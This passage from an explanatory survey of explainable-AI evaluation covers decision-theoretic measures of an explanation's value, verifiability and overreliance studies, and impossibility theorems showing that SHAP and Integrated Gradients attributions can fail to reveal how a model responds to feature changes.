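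The misoptimising agent has correct beliefs but often chooses badly. Guo and colleagues model her with the softmax rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. In the biopsy problem, she would order biopsies for 53% of suspicious cases and 40% of clear ones. Her average utility would be 0.43, below the baseline of 0.50. An explanation could help her judge how far to trust the model. Suppose the model recommends a biopsy for suspicious cases only. She follows each recommendation with a probability equal to the model's chance of being right about the disease, which is 63% for suspicious cases and 90% for clear ones, and otherwise chooses as before. Her average utility then rises to 0.53.

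Showing her those two percentages would help just as much. To get them from an attribution, she would have to compare the highlighted features with those she would have used, which works only if they match more often when the model is right. Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count uncertainty measures as part of explainable AI, since the probability that a prediction is correct is direct information about the state.

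The uninformed agent knows nothing about how the features or the predictions relate to the state. If a heat map marks the heart, she does not know whether that makes disease more likely. If she also requires some evidence of her own before changing her mind, she can benefit only from an explanation that gives information about the state directly, such as "this prediction has a 63% chance of being correct". Attributions may therefore show no benefit in an experiment on people who know nothing about the task, even if experts would gain from them.

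### Must an explanation let the user verify the advice?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue for a much stricter condition. They consider only decisions in which an AI gives a recommendation and a person decides, not debugging, auditing or learning new facts from a model. Their test is whether the person and the AI together do better than either does alone (complementary performance). They claim that an explanation can bring this about only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation.

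Fok and Weld's main illustration is a maze. An AI says that a route to the exit exists and highlights it. Finding a route can take a long search, but a person can quickly follow the highlighted one to confirm that it reaches the exit. If it crosses a wall, the person knows only that this route is wrong, since another may exist. Verification also depends on the question. If the AI has to say which of three exits is closest, a route to one exit is not enough to verify its answer. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest route to each of the three would be enough.

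Even a poor AI can be useful if people can verify its advice. In one example, two people sort images into 1,000 classes with help from an AI that is right 10% of the time. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. If both can tell when the AI is right and otherwise answer for themselves, Avery's accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake's to 55%.

Highlighted text lets a reader verify an answer in some tasks but not in others. If a system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader needs no further check. If a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still does not know how the review ends. In Fok and Weld's example, it ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted praise is a believable reason for a wrong answer, so it does not expose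 the mistake. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and a user who notices the bad reason may reject the correct answer. Even if she does not reject it, she has to solve the problem herself and saves no time. For predictions such as whether a defendant will reoffend, nothing available at the time of the decision can show whether the prediction is correct.

Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They class the explanations in five of these as allowing verification, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those studies people performed as well with only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known. The five successes also came from mazes and question answering, while most of the failures came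 from tasks such as predicting income or reoffending, where complementary performance may be harder to achieve with any explanation.

Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can help a user without showing whether the advice is right. It may correlate with the state in a way she can read more easily than the features, or it may direct her to her own knowledge. The doctor who cannot judge heart size is an example of both. Alone, she and the model each average 0.55. The model recommends a biopsy for every suspicious case. With the map that follows heart size, she averages 0.58, so she and the model achieve complementary performance. But she has not verified the model's advice, since one in six of the patients she sends for a biopsy is healthy.

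This example refutes the claim if verifying the advice means establishing that it is right. But Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, and they expect a route to help even if only 90% of its length is highlighted. They could say that the map partly verifies the advice because it raises the chance of disease from 0.63 to 0.83. If any such change counts as verification, though, their position is nearly the same as Guo and colleagues' and no longer rules out attributions in advance.

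Guo and colleagues have shown only that attributions can help. The doctor's gain required a map that followed heart size and a user who knew what heart size meant. The 24 results without verification suggest that real studies rarely meet such conditions. These results don't rule out that explanations without verification sometimes improve people's decisions, because a person can improve a great deal and still do worse than the AI alone. Verification is best seen as the most reliable known way for an explanation to help people use an AI's advice, rather than as a requirement.

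### The effort of checking

Even a person who could work out the answer may not think it worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against what they could gain from it. The paper measures overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accept.

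A simplified version of the account shows when an explanation should matter. Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a correct answer earns b, and checking always leads to the correct answer. Checking then adds 0.2b to a person's expected earnings, so it is worthwhile if the effort, measured in the same units as b, is less than 0.2b. An explanation that reduces this effort from c₀ to c₁ changes what she does only if c₁ < 0.2b < c₀. If the task is easy, she would have checked anyway, and if the explanation is hard to follow, she still will not check.

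Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as "left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10 (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard). The estimates below are on the scale of the statistical model, where zero means no difference and a positive number means more overreliance in the condition named first.

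| Comparison | Maze | Difference in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation vs highlighted route | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No explanation vs highlighted route | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation vs highlighted route | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written vs highlighted route | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written vs highlighted route | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
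| Bonus of 1 cent vs 50 cents per maze | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The highlighted route clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes, where it also raised accuracy. Written routes, which take more work to follow, did no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the 15 participants who saw the part of the route beyond the wall in blue never accepted a wrong suggestion. The higher bonus also reduced overreliance, as the account predicts. In the simplified version, it raises the effort worth putting into a check from 0.2 cents to 10 cents.

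The last study measured how much participants would give up for an explanation. They chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze without an explanation and earning fewer for solving it with one, and the lower offer rose or fell after each choice. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. In the medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about two cents.

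The utility u(a, s) does not include the effort of thinking. If a researcher subtracts a term for that effort, an explanation can have value even for a person who would have reached the right answer without it, because it can save them effort. An experiment that measures only accuracy will not detect that benefit.

It is unclear how far the maze results extend to other tasks. Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues began two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped them early because the effects looked small. They suspect that even the hard version, with five paragraphs, took little effort, since many participants reported skimming or searching for key words. They then chose mazes, whose difficulty they could control. The maze routes were also perfect explanations, because a wall always revealed a wrong answer, whereas they note that SHAP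 explanations do not necessarily show whether a prediction is true.

A SHAP chart can reduce the effort the loan officer spends checking an applicant's file for mistakes. If the longest bar is for two late payments, she knows to confirm that entry with the bank first, and if it is wrong, she has a good reason to overrule the model. The chart does little to help her check whether the applicant will repay, because no amount of effort could settle that today.

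## Three measures of an explanation's value and how to estimate them

An ideal agent who already sees the features gains nothing from an attribution, so an explanation's value has to be measured another way. Guo and colleagues use three measures: how much an ideal agent could gain from the features, how much of that gain people miss when they decide without the explanation, and how much better people decide once they have it.

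### The theoretic, human-complementary and behavioural values

The theoretic value is what the ideal agent gains from the features X:

Δ_theoretic = R_X − R_∅

The explanation Z does not appear in this formula, so LIME, SHAP and a random heat map all have the same theoretic value on the same task. In the biopsy problem, that value is 0.05 with any heat map. Guo and colleagues consider this an advantage because a researcher can find out whether a task is worth studying before choosing or inventing a method.

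The human-complementary value is the part of the possible gain that people do not already capture without the explanation. To calculate it, a researcher collects people's decisions on a set of cases, calls them A^H, and treats them as a signal. The value is what the ideal agent gains when it sees the features as well as those decisions:

Δ_complementary = R_{X∪A^H} − R_{A^H}

The people may already have the model's prediction when they make these decisions. They lack only the explanation.

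The behavioural value is the measured effect of showing the explanation. If B is people's average utility with it and B₀ their average without it, then

Δ_behavioural = B − B₀

Researchers estimate this by running an experiment in which they randomly assign who sees the explanation. They usually fit a statistical model that accounts for differences between participants and for the order of the cases.

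Suppose a doctor in the biopsy problem sees the radiograph and the model's score. She never orders a biopsy after a clear radiograph. After a suspicious one, she orders a biopsy 75% of the time without the heat map and 90% of the time with it, and the cases she skips are no healthier than the rest. Her results for 100 patients would be as follows:

| Decision-maker | Biopsies | Points from biopsies | Points from skipping | Average utility |
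|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed action | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Doctor without the map | 28.5 | 18 | 35.75 | 0.5375 |
| Doctor with the map | 34.2 | 21.6 | 32.9 | 0.545 |
| Ideal agent | 38 | 24 | 31 | 0.55 |

An ideal agent who saw only her decisions would copy them. Of the patients she selects without the map, 63% have the disease, and of the others only 17% do. R_{A^H} is therefore 0.5375, and the human-complementary value is 0.55 − 0.5375 = 0.0125. The behavioural value is 0.545 − 0.5375 = 0.0075. That is 60% of the human-complementary value, so the map helped her gain more than half of what she had been missing. The behavioural value is only 15% of the theoretic value, mostly because she had already captured 75% of the theoretic value without the map.

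### What the explanation conveys by itself

Since the theoretic value is the same for every method, Guo and colleagues split it in two to compare methods. The independent part is what the ideal agent would gain from seeing the explanation and nothing else. The contextual part is what it would gain by then moving from the explanation to the features:

Δ_theoretic = (R_Z − R_∅) + (R_X − R_Z)

The human-complementary value splits in the same way, with the doctor's decisions added to every signal:

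Δ_complementary = (R_{Z∪A^H} − R_{A^H}) + (R_{X∪A^H} − R_{Z∪A^H})

The two splits can rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose that three quarters of the suspicious radiographs show plain signs of disease, the rest show faint signs, and disease is equally likely in both groups. The doctor orders a biopsy whenever the signs are plain and misses all the faint ones, which again gives her an average of 0.5375. One heat map highlights only plain signs, and another highlights only faint signs.

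| Heat map | Independent part of the theoretic value | Independent part of the human-complementary value |
|---|---|---|
| Lights up for plain signs | 0.0375 | 0 |
| Lights up for faint signs | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

When each map is judged alone, the map for plain signs is three times as informative as the other. But it shows this doctor only what she has already noticed, while the other map would raise her performance to the benchmark.

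Guo and colleagues warn that a ranking by independent value may not match how well the explanations work in practice. A map with an independent value of zero can still help a doctor. If it marks where she should look, and the marked spots are distributed the same way in healthy and diseased patients, the map alone gives no information about disease. It may still lead her to a shadow she would have missed. All of its benefit would then come through the contextual part.

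### Gains larger than the theoretic value

The theoretic and human-complementary values are never negative, but the behavioural value can be. If the random map from the biopsy problem led the doctor to order biopsies for only half the suspicious cases, her average would fall from 0.5375 to 0.525, so the behavioural value would be −0.0125.

The behavioural value can also exceed the theoretic value. The doctor who orders biopsies for every suspicious case and half of the clear ones averages 0.425. Only 39% of the patients she selects have the disease, so an ideal agent who saw only her decisions would order no biopsies and average 0.50. The human-complementary value is therefore 0.05, the same as the theoretic value. If an explanation stopped her from ordering biopsies after clear radiographs, she would average 0.55, and its behavioural value would be 0.125. The benchmark still limits her average,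 but she can improve by more than the theoretic value because she starts below the baseline.

In this case, an instruction never to order a biopsy would have raised her average by 0.075, or 60% of the improvement, even though it contains no information about individual patients. A researcher who reports only the difference between two conditions would credit the whole improvement to the explanation. To avoid this, Jessica Hullman advises comparing how people perform when they have the explanation to the benchmark, and comparing the improvement to the other two values.

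### Decisions as evidence of what people know

R_X is a ceiling on human performance only if people know nothing beyond the features in the data. A doctor, for example, may have examined the patient or read other test results. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) handle this in a companion paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, by assuming that any information people use will eventually show up as variation in their decisions. A researcher who cannot record what the doctor knows can then add her decisions to the features and use R_{X∪A^H} as the ceiling instead of R_X.

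Guo and colleagues also write the human-complementary value as R_X − R_{A^H}. This gives the same result as the formula with both signals when the decisions contain no information beyond the features, as in the examples so far. But suppose the doctor ignores the radiograph and orders a biopsy whenever a blood test is positive, which happens in half of diseased patients and never in healthy ones. She averages 0.575, so the shorter formula gives 0.55 − 0.575 = −0.025, although an ideal agent can never do worse by seeing a radiograph. The formula with both signals gives zero if the two tests err independently, because after a negative blood test, even a suspicious radiograph leaves the chance of disease at 46%, too low to justify a biopsy.

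A doctor's decisions reveal less of what she knows than her stated probabilities would, and they reveal nothing about knowledge she has not used. For example, a map that marks the heart might remind her that the patient complained of breathlessness, and she could then do better than even R_{X∪A^H}.

The same calculation can show what information people fail to use. Guo, Wu and colleagues applied it to an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their decisions contained about 30%, so they left much of the AI's information unused. Knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to people's unaided decisions than to the AI's predictions, which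 suggests that people paid too little attention to flickering.

A researcher deciding whether to run a study will want to know whether a high human-complementary value predicts a real improvement. Guo, Wu and colleagues checked this with 34,783 predictions by 1,088 people on four tasks. They measured the value of an AI's stated confidence, not of an explanation, and scored predictions by squared error.

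| Task | Human-complementary value of the AI's advice | Actual reduction in error | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 | 37% |

They conclude that the measure predicts the improvement, but four tasks are weak evidence, and of the two tasks with the lowest values, the one with the lower value showed the larger improvement. Their online experiment on house prices gives the conclusion less support. One of two equally accurate models had more than twice the human-complementary value of the other (4.6 against 2.0 percentage points of error), but it reduced participants' errors by only slightly more (6.2 against 6.0 points), a difference that was not statistically significant. A high value shows that people could improve, but how much of that improvement they achieve varies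 greatly.

### Estimating the benchmark from data

To estimate these values, a researcher needs a set of cases with the features, the model's prediction, the explanation and the true state. If the signal has only a few possible values, she can count how often each one occurs with each state. Counting works poorly for images and texts because hardly any two are identical. If all 100 radiographs in the biopsy problem differ, each occurs with exactly one outcome. An agent who treated those frequencies as probabilities would order biopsies for only the 30 diseased patients and average 0.65. The estimated theoretic value would then be 0.15, three times the true value, and the frequencies would not help the agent decide what to do with a new radiograph.

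Guo and colleagues correct this by grouping similar signals into clusters and checking the result on cases that the estimate has not used:

1. Split the cases at random into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Choose how many clusters to use for the explanations and for the features. In the chest X-ray demonstration, Guo and colleagues try 10, 20 and so on up to 100.
3. Cluster the explanations. Then take the cases that share an explanation cluster and a prediction, and cluster their features.
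4. Use the training set to estimate the probability of each state in each feature cluster, and from that the best action.
5. Apply those actions to both sets. Reject the clustering if the average utility in the training set exceeds the average in the held-out set by more than a small tolerance, such as 0.01.
6. Repeat with other numbers of clusters, and keep the clustering with the highest average utility among those not rejected.

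With one cluster per radiograph, the agent would average 0.65 in the training set but only 0.50, the baseline, in the held-out set, so step 5 would reject that clustering. Two clusters that separated suspicious radiographs from clear ones would average about 0.55 in both sets and pass. The nesting in step 3 ensures that anyone who knows a case's feature cluster also knows its explanation cluster. Without it, the estimates could make a heat map look more informative than the radiograph it was computed from.

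The estimate can still be too high because the algorithm takes the average in step 6 over all cases, including the training set, and picks the best of many clusterings. An error close to the tolerance of 0.01 would matter little for a theoretic value of 0.12, but it would be nearly as large as the doctor's human-complementary value of 0.0125.

Poor clusters can instead lower the estimate. A cluster label is a garbling of the original image, so by Blackwell's theorem the true benchmark with clusters can never exceed the benchmark with the images. If the algorithm grouped radiographs by the patient's build instead of by signs of disease, the theoretic value would appear to be zero. A low estimate may therefore mean either that the features are uninformative or that the clustering discarded the useful information, so a researcher should try another way of representing the images before giving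 up on the task.

Participants in the user study who see the original radiographs, or heat maps of them, could beat a benchmark based on cluster labels, so Guo and colleagues say the study should show participants the clustered signals. One possibility is to superimpose all the images in a cluster and compute the prediction and heat map from the composite.

This keeps the comparison strict but makes the task less realistic, since radiologists don't diagnose patients from composites. Guo and colleagues' re-analysis of a study on beer and book reviews uses decisions from people who had read the full texts. For such a study, a benchmark estimated from clusters is a reference point that people could in principle exceed.

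#### Estimating with a predictive model

The companion paper avoids clusters. Guo, Wu and colleagues train one model to predict the state from the features and the human decisions together, and another to predict it from the decisions alone. They take the best action under each model's stated probability and average the difference in payoff. For this to work, the probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that of all the cases given a 30% chance of disease, about 30% should have it. Guo, Wu and colleagues prove that one kind of error in the estimate is at most

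2 × (highest payoff − lowest payoff) × ECE

where ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. The error in question is the utility lost by responding wrongly to the model's own probabilities. The bound does not cover information that the model failed to find. A model that gave every patient the same 30% chance of disease would be perfectly calibrated in the biopsy problem, and the estimated value of the radiograph would be zero.

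Guo, Wu and colleagues estimated the value of chest X-rays with three kinds of predictive model, using a quadratic payoff between 0 and 1:

| Predictive model | Average payoff | Calibration error | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.834 | 0.039 | 0.086 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.841 | 0.026 | 0.108 |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 0.036 | 0.076 |

The highest estimate is over 40% above the lowest, for the same images and the same payoff. Gradient boosting has the smallest calibration error, but the bound still allows its estimate to be off by 0.052, about half the estimate. The value is the average payoff minus a baseline that depends only on how common the disease is. The neural network has the highest average payoff, so it should also have the highest value, but it has the lowest. Subtracting the last column from the first gives three different baselines, between 0.73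 and 0.78, which suggests that the three estimates are not strictly comparable. Reporting a single estimate from one method would hide this uncertainty.

### When the utility is uncertain

The biopsy calculation assumes that skipping pays 0.5, but users may disagree about that. Doctors, for example, may consider a missed disease worse in a young patient than in an old one. Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating the value for many utility functions at once. Each is a V-shaped scoring rule, which has a single threshold μ. For a reported probability p, a state s that is 1 for disease and 0 for health, and a threshold of at most ½, the rule is

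u_μ(p, s) = ½ − ½ · (s − μ)/(1 − μ) if p ≤ μ

u_μ(p, s) = ½ + ½ · (s − μ)/(1 − μ) if p > μ

For thresholds above ½, disease and health swap roles. When μ = ½, the rule is simple accuracy, so a report scores 1 if it is on the correct side of the threshold and 0 if it is on the wrong side. The name comes from the shape of a graph of the best expected score against a person's belief. The score falls in a straight line to its lowest point at μ and then rises again.

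These rules cover every decision problem with two states. In any such problem, the best expected utility is a convex function of belief, which equals a weighted sum of V-shaped functions plus a straight line. The straight line adds nothing to the value of information, because beliefs average to the prior. So if one signal is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is worth at least as much in every two-state decision problem.

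On this scale, the radiograph in the biopsy problem is worth 0.18 at a threshold of 30%, 0.10 at 50% and nothing at 70%. The value at 50% is twice the earlier 0.05 because the V-shaped rule widens the range of payoffs. The radiograph is worth nothing at any threshold below 10% or above 63%, because the probability of disease after a radiograph is either 10% or 63%.

Guo and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest value over all thresholds from 0 to 1 as a worst case. As they define it, that minimum is zero for every signal, even a perfect test. When the threshold is close to zero, a doctor would order a biopsy for almost anyone, and sparing healthy patients the biopsy gains almost nothing. The worst case is useful only if the researcher limits the range to thresholds real users might have. If doctors disagree about whether to act at 30% or 50%, the radiograph is worth at least 0.10 to all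 of them.

The whole range of thresholds is more useful for comparing signals. Guo, Wu and colleagues calculated how much information five image models would add to radiologists' reports, at thresholds spaced 0.01 apart. VisionTransformer added the most at every threshold, and Inception v3 added the least. The differences were slight, but if they are real, a hospital could choose VisionTransformer without first agreeing on how serious a missed diagnosis is.

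### The chest X-ray demonstration

Guo and colleagues tried their method on the doctor's biopsy decision using MIMIC, a large collection of anonymised hospital records. The disease was cardiac dysfunction, which they inferred from two blood tests, troponin and NT-proBNP, using cut-offs that depend on age. They set the payoff for skipping the biopsy at 0.5 for the demonstration. They adapted an existing radiology model to make predictions.

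The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline, so the radiographs leave room for an explanation to help. Guo and colleagues then compared how informative four explanations were alone: LIME, SHAP, the nearest-neighbour example and the counterfactual example. Both kinds of example had a higher independent value than LIME or SHAP, probably because a similar radiograph shows much of what is in the patient's own, whereas an attribution map shows only which parts influenced the model. All four values were well below 0.12, so even with the best explanation, a doctor would have to get most of the useful information from the patient's radiograph.

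The ranking does not show that examples would help doctors more, because a doctor also sees the radiograph and needs the explanation least for what the radiograph makes obvious. Estimating what each explanation would add to doctors' knowledge requires their decisions, and the records contain none about this hypothetical biopsy. Guo and colleagues derived decisions by applying a rule to eight findings in the radiologists' reports, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. The radiologists were describing an image without considering payoffs, so a human-complementary value based on these decisions depends on the rule as well as on what the radiologists knew.

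The labels are also limited to patients who had a troponin or NT-proBNP test. Doctors tend to order these tests when they suspect heart trouble, so the estimated rates of disease describe patients whom a doctor chose to test, and the value of a radiograph could be quite different for everyone else. Biopsies would cause the same problem, because patients who skip them never find out whether they had the disease.

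An earlier version of the paper reports both the theoretic and human-complementary values for another task, estimating house prices in Ames, Iowa from the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the exterior material. For the ideal agent, these three features reduced the average percentage error by 24.2 points. When the agent also had simulated human guesses, the features reduced it by only 9 points, so the guesses already contained much of the same information. The simulated guesses came from a linear formula fitted to real sale prices, and an explanation could probably add more to real people's guesses.

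### The order of checks

Jessica Hullman recommends working through the three values from easiest to hardest to estimate. The researcher starts with the theoretic value, which requires no participants. If it is low, no explanation can help much by drawing out information about individual cases, and she should look for another task or a different mix of cases. If it is high, she asks people from the intended group to decide some cases without the explanation and calculates the human-complementary value. If that is low, they already use most of the information in the features, though an explanation might add more for novices or on harder cases. She runs the experiment that measures the behavioural value only if both values are high. If people still fall well short of the benchmark with the explanation, they are missing information that is available, so the next step is to redesign the explanation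 or train its users.

Guo and colleagues judge whether the theoretic value is high by comparing it with the baseline. In the biopsy problem, the value of 0.05 is 10% of the baseline of 0.50. But this percentage depends on the zero point of the utility scale, which is arbitrary. Adding one point to every payoff would change no decision, yet it would raise the baseline to 1.50 and lower the percentage to 3%. The 25% in the chest X-ray demonstration would shrink in the same way. Comparing the value with the gain from a perfect test avoids this problem. The radiograph provides a third of that gain (0.05 out of 0.15) on either scale.

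The researcher should also compare both values with the precision of her experiment. If she scores each of the doctor's decisions by the patient's actual condition and treats the decisions as independent, she would need about 21,000 decisions with the heat map and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the behavioural value of 0.0075 at the usual 5% significance level. Even if the map raised the doctor's performance all the way to the benchmark, she would need about 8,000 of each to detect the improvement. If she instead scores each decision by its expected payoff given the radiograph, which removes chance variation in individual patients' conditions, about 1,000 of each would be enough to detect 0.0075. These expected payoffs depend on the estimated information model, so any error in the clustering would affect the scores.

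## What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot tell a user about a model

SHAP scores can contain information about a model that its prediction for one input does not, but users often want to know how the prediction would respond if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that neither SHAP nor Integrated Gradients is guaranteed to answer this question better than a coin toss, unless the user knows something more about the model.

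### Testing a hypothesis with an attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as choosing between two hypotheses about how a model f behaves near an input x. They apply this to two tasks. In recourse, a person wants to change a prediction and needs to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. In spurious-feature detection, an engineer suspects that an image model relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark. The null hypothesis is that the output stays constant when that feature changes by up to δ, and the alternative is that it varies significantly.

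The user sees only the attribution and applies a fixed rule to it, such as "reject the null if the watermark's score is above 0.1". Sensitivity is the probability that she rejects the null when it is false, and specificity is the probability that she keeps it when it is true. Since she does not know which model she has, the theorem uses the lowest value of each across all the models in a class. If she ignored the attribution and rejected the null at random 70% of the time, her sensitivity would be 70% and her specificity 30%, and the two would add up to 100% at any other rate too.

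The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. When the baseline consists of many inputs, completeness means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average baseline prediction. Linearity, as Bilodeau and colleagues use it here, concerns models that add up a separate function of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p). In such a model, the score of feature j must depend only on f_j. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. If the class of models includes piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do, then for any such method and any rule,

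specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

### One prediction, four models

The problem appears even in models with a single feature. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, then by completeness the feature's score is the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

| Model | Score | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | +1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 3x − 2x² | +1 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.88 |
| The smaller of 2x and 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
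| 1 + 2x − 2x² | 0 | 1.18 | 1 | 0.78 |

All four models make the same prediction, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the feature the same score in the first three. But a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output, lowers the second's and doesn't change the third's. In the fourth model, the feature's score is zero, but the same increase changes the output more than it does in the first.

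### The proof

The general proof builds such pairs for any number of features.

1. Take additive models that differ only in the term f_j. By linearity, all the other features have the same scores in each of them. By completeness, the score of feature j is f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)], where X_j is the feature's value in the baseline.
2. Choose any behaviour for f_j within δ of x_j, such as rising, falling or staying flat.
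3. Outside that range, bend f_j up or down until its average over the baseline produces whatever score is wanted. This works as long as some of the baseline lies outside the range.
4. Build one model for which the null hypothesis is true and another for which it is false, with the same scores. A rule that sees only the scores must reject the null with the same probability r for both. Its sensitivity is then at most r and its specificity at most 1 − r.

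The models in step 4 can also have the same output at x, so the prediction would not help the user tell them apart.

Many different models can produce the same SHAP scores, because SHAP discards much of what it computes. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, note that the scores for d features depend on 2^d − 1 average predictions, one for each set of features that the method can hold fixed or leave free. With ten features, SHAP reduces 1,023 averages to ten scores.

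### What goes wrong in recourse and spurious-feature detection

The refused applicant's SHAP chart pointed in the right direction because the lender's model was linear. More flexible credit models can behave oddly. For example, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* describes an applicant earning $4,100 a month whom a boosted decision tree model would approve only if that income fell by at least $581.

The same work measured how often lists of top-scoring features include a useful one. In the home-equity data, 41.0% of refused applicants could get approved by changing one feature. A list of the four features with the highest SHAP scores included such a feature for only 22.7% of those refused, and a LIME list did for 7.3%. Some of the listed features were ones nobody can change. Leaving those out raised the figures to 29.7% and 23.2%, so the SHAP list still lacked a useful feature for more than a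 quarter of the applicants who could get approved by changing just one.

For spurious features, the danger is that SHAP gives the credit to the wrong feature. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes models in which the only relevant feature for a prediction gets a SHAP score of exactly zero. A model with two yes-or-no features, A and B, shows how this can happen. Suppose all four combinations are equally common and the model's outputs are as follows:

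| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input is A = 1 and B = 1. Changing B alone does not affect the output, while changing A alone lowers it from 1 to 0. The average output is 1.5. Learning A first lowers the expected output by 0.5, to 1, and learning B then changes nothing. Learning B first lowers the expected output to 0.5, and learning A then raises it by 0.5, to 1. SHAP averages over the two orders, so A scores 0 and B scores −0.5. If B were a watermark and A the object in the picture, an engineer would conclude from these scores that the prediction depended only on the watermark.

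### Worst cases and averages

The theorem is about the worst-case model in a class. Expected utility instead averages over models, weighting each by its probability, so an attribution can be valuable on average even when it guarantees nothing.

Suppose a user knows that her model has the form c + ax + bx², where a and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. Her input is 1, and she earns 1 point for correctly saying whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output. With a baseline of 0, the feature's score is a + b, while the model's slope at her input is a + 2b. The two have the same sign in 90% of draws. If she answers according to the sign of the score, she earns 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.50 for guessing, so the score has a value of 0.40 in this decision problem. But the models x and 3x − 2x² both give a score of 1, and their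 slopes at her input are 1 and −1. No rule based only on the score can therefore guarantee better results than guessing for every model of this form.

That value depends on the baseline and on the prior over models. If the baseline is equally likely to be −1 or +1, the score equals a, and its sign is right in only 65% of draws. If the user knows that her model is either x or 3x − 2x², the score has no value to her, whatever probability she assigns to each.

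Guo and colleagues' worst case over decision thresholds fixes the joint distribution of signals and states and varies the utility function, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues vary the model and assume no distribution over models. Bilodeau and colleagues' guarantee matters most when someone else chooses the model and has a reason to mislead. A lender who knew which rule an auditor applied to SHAP scores could look for a model that passed the audit and still behaved as the lender wished. An engineer examining her own model has less reason to fear a contrived function and needs to know how well attributions work on ordinary ones.

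Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real datasets, then compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients feature scores with how the networks behaved near each input. They tested recourse on a wine-quality dataset and spurious features on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In both cases, the tests' sensitivity and specificity were close to what random guessing can achieve, even if the guesses favor one answer. Accuracy was sometimes above 50%, but guessing can also exceed 50% when one answer is more common. These results matter more in practice than the theorem because nobody had designed the networks to make the attributions fail.

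Gradients and LIME did better in some of the experiments. Neither is complete in general, so the theorem does not cover them. A gradient is the slope of the model at the input, which is what a user needs to know for the recourse task if the change is small enough. LIME, which gives more weight to altered inputs close to the original, also beat SHAP when researchers trained simulated users on a similar what-if task. SHAP and Integrated Gradients depend on the model's behaviour all the way from the input to the baseline, which may be far from any change the user is considering.

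*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reported a more favourable result for SHAP, using scores for features found by a sparse autoencoder. On 100 sentences, the researchers switched features off and compared the effects with each sentence's own SHAP scores and with scores averaged over many examples. The sentence's own scores were better at predicting the direction of the effect, even among features that were active in the sentence. They were also better at ranking features by importance, but not when only active features were counted. So individual SHAP scores contained some information about direction that was lost in averaging. This does not contradict the experiments on recourse, because switching a feature off is a large change, which is probably closer to the comparison SHAP makes than a small change around the current value is.

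### Querying the model directly

Both tasks are much easier for a user who can run the model herself. To learn whether 3x − 2x² rises or falls at x = 1, she can try 1.1 and see the output drop from 1 to 0.88.

For spurious features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many tries she needs. They assume that the model is L-Lipschitz, which means that its output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. The user tries n random values within δ of the current one and concludes that the model uses the feature if any of them changes the output. If ε is the scale of the changes she wants to detect, then

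specificity = 1 and sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

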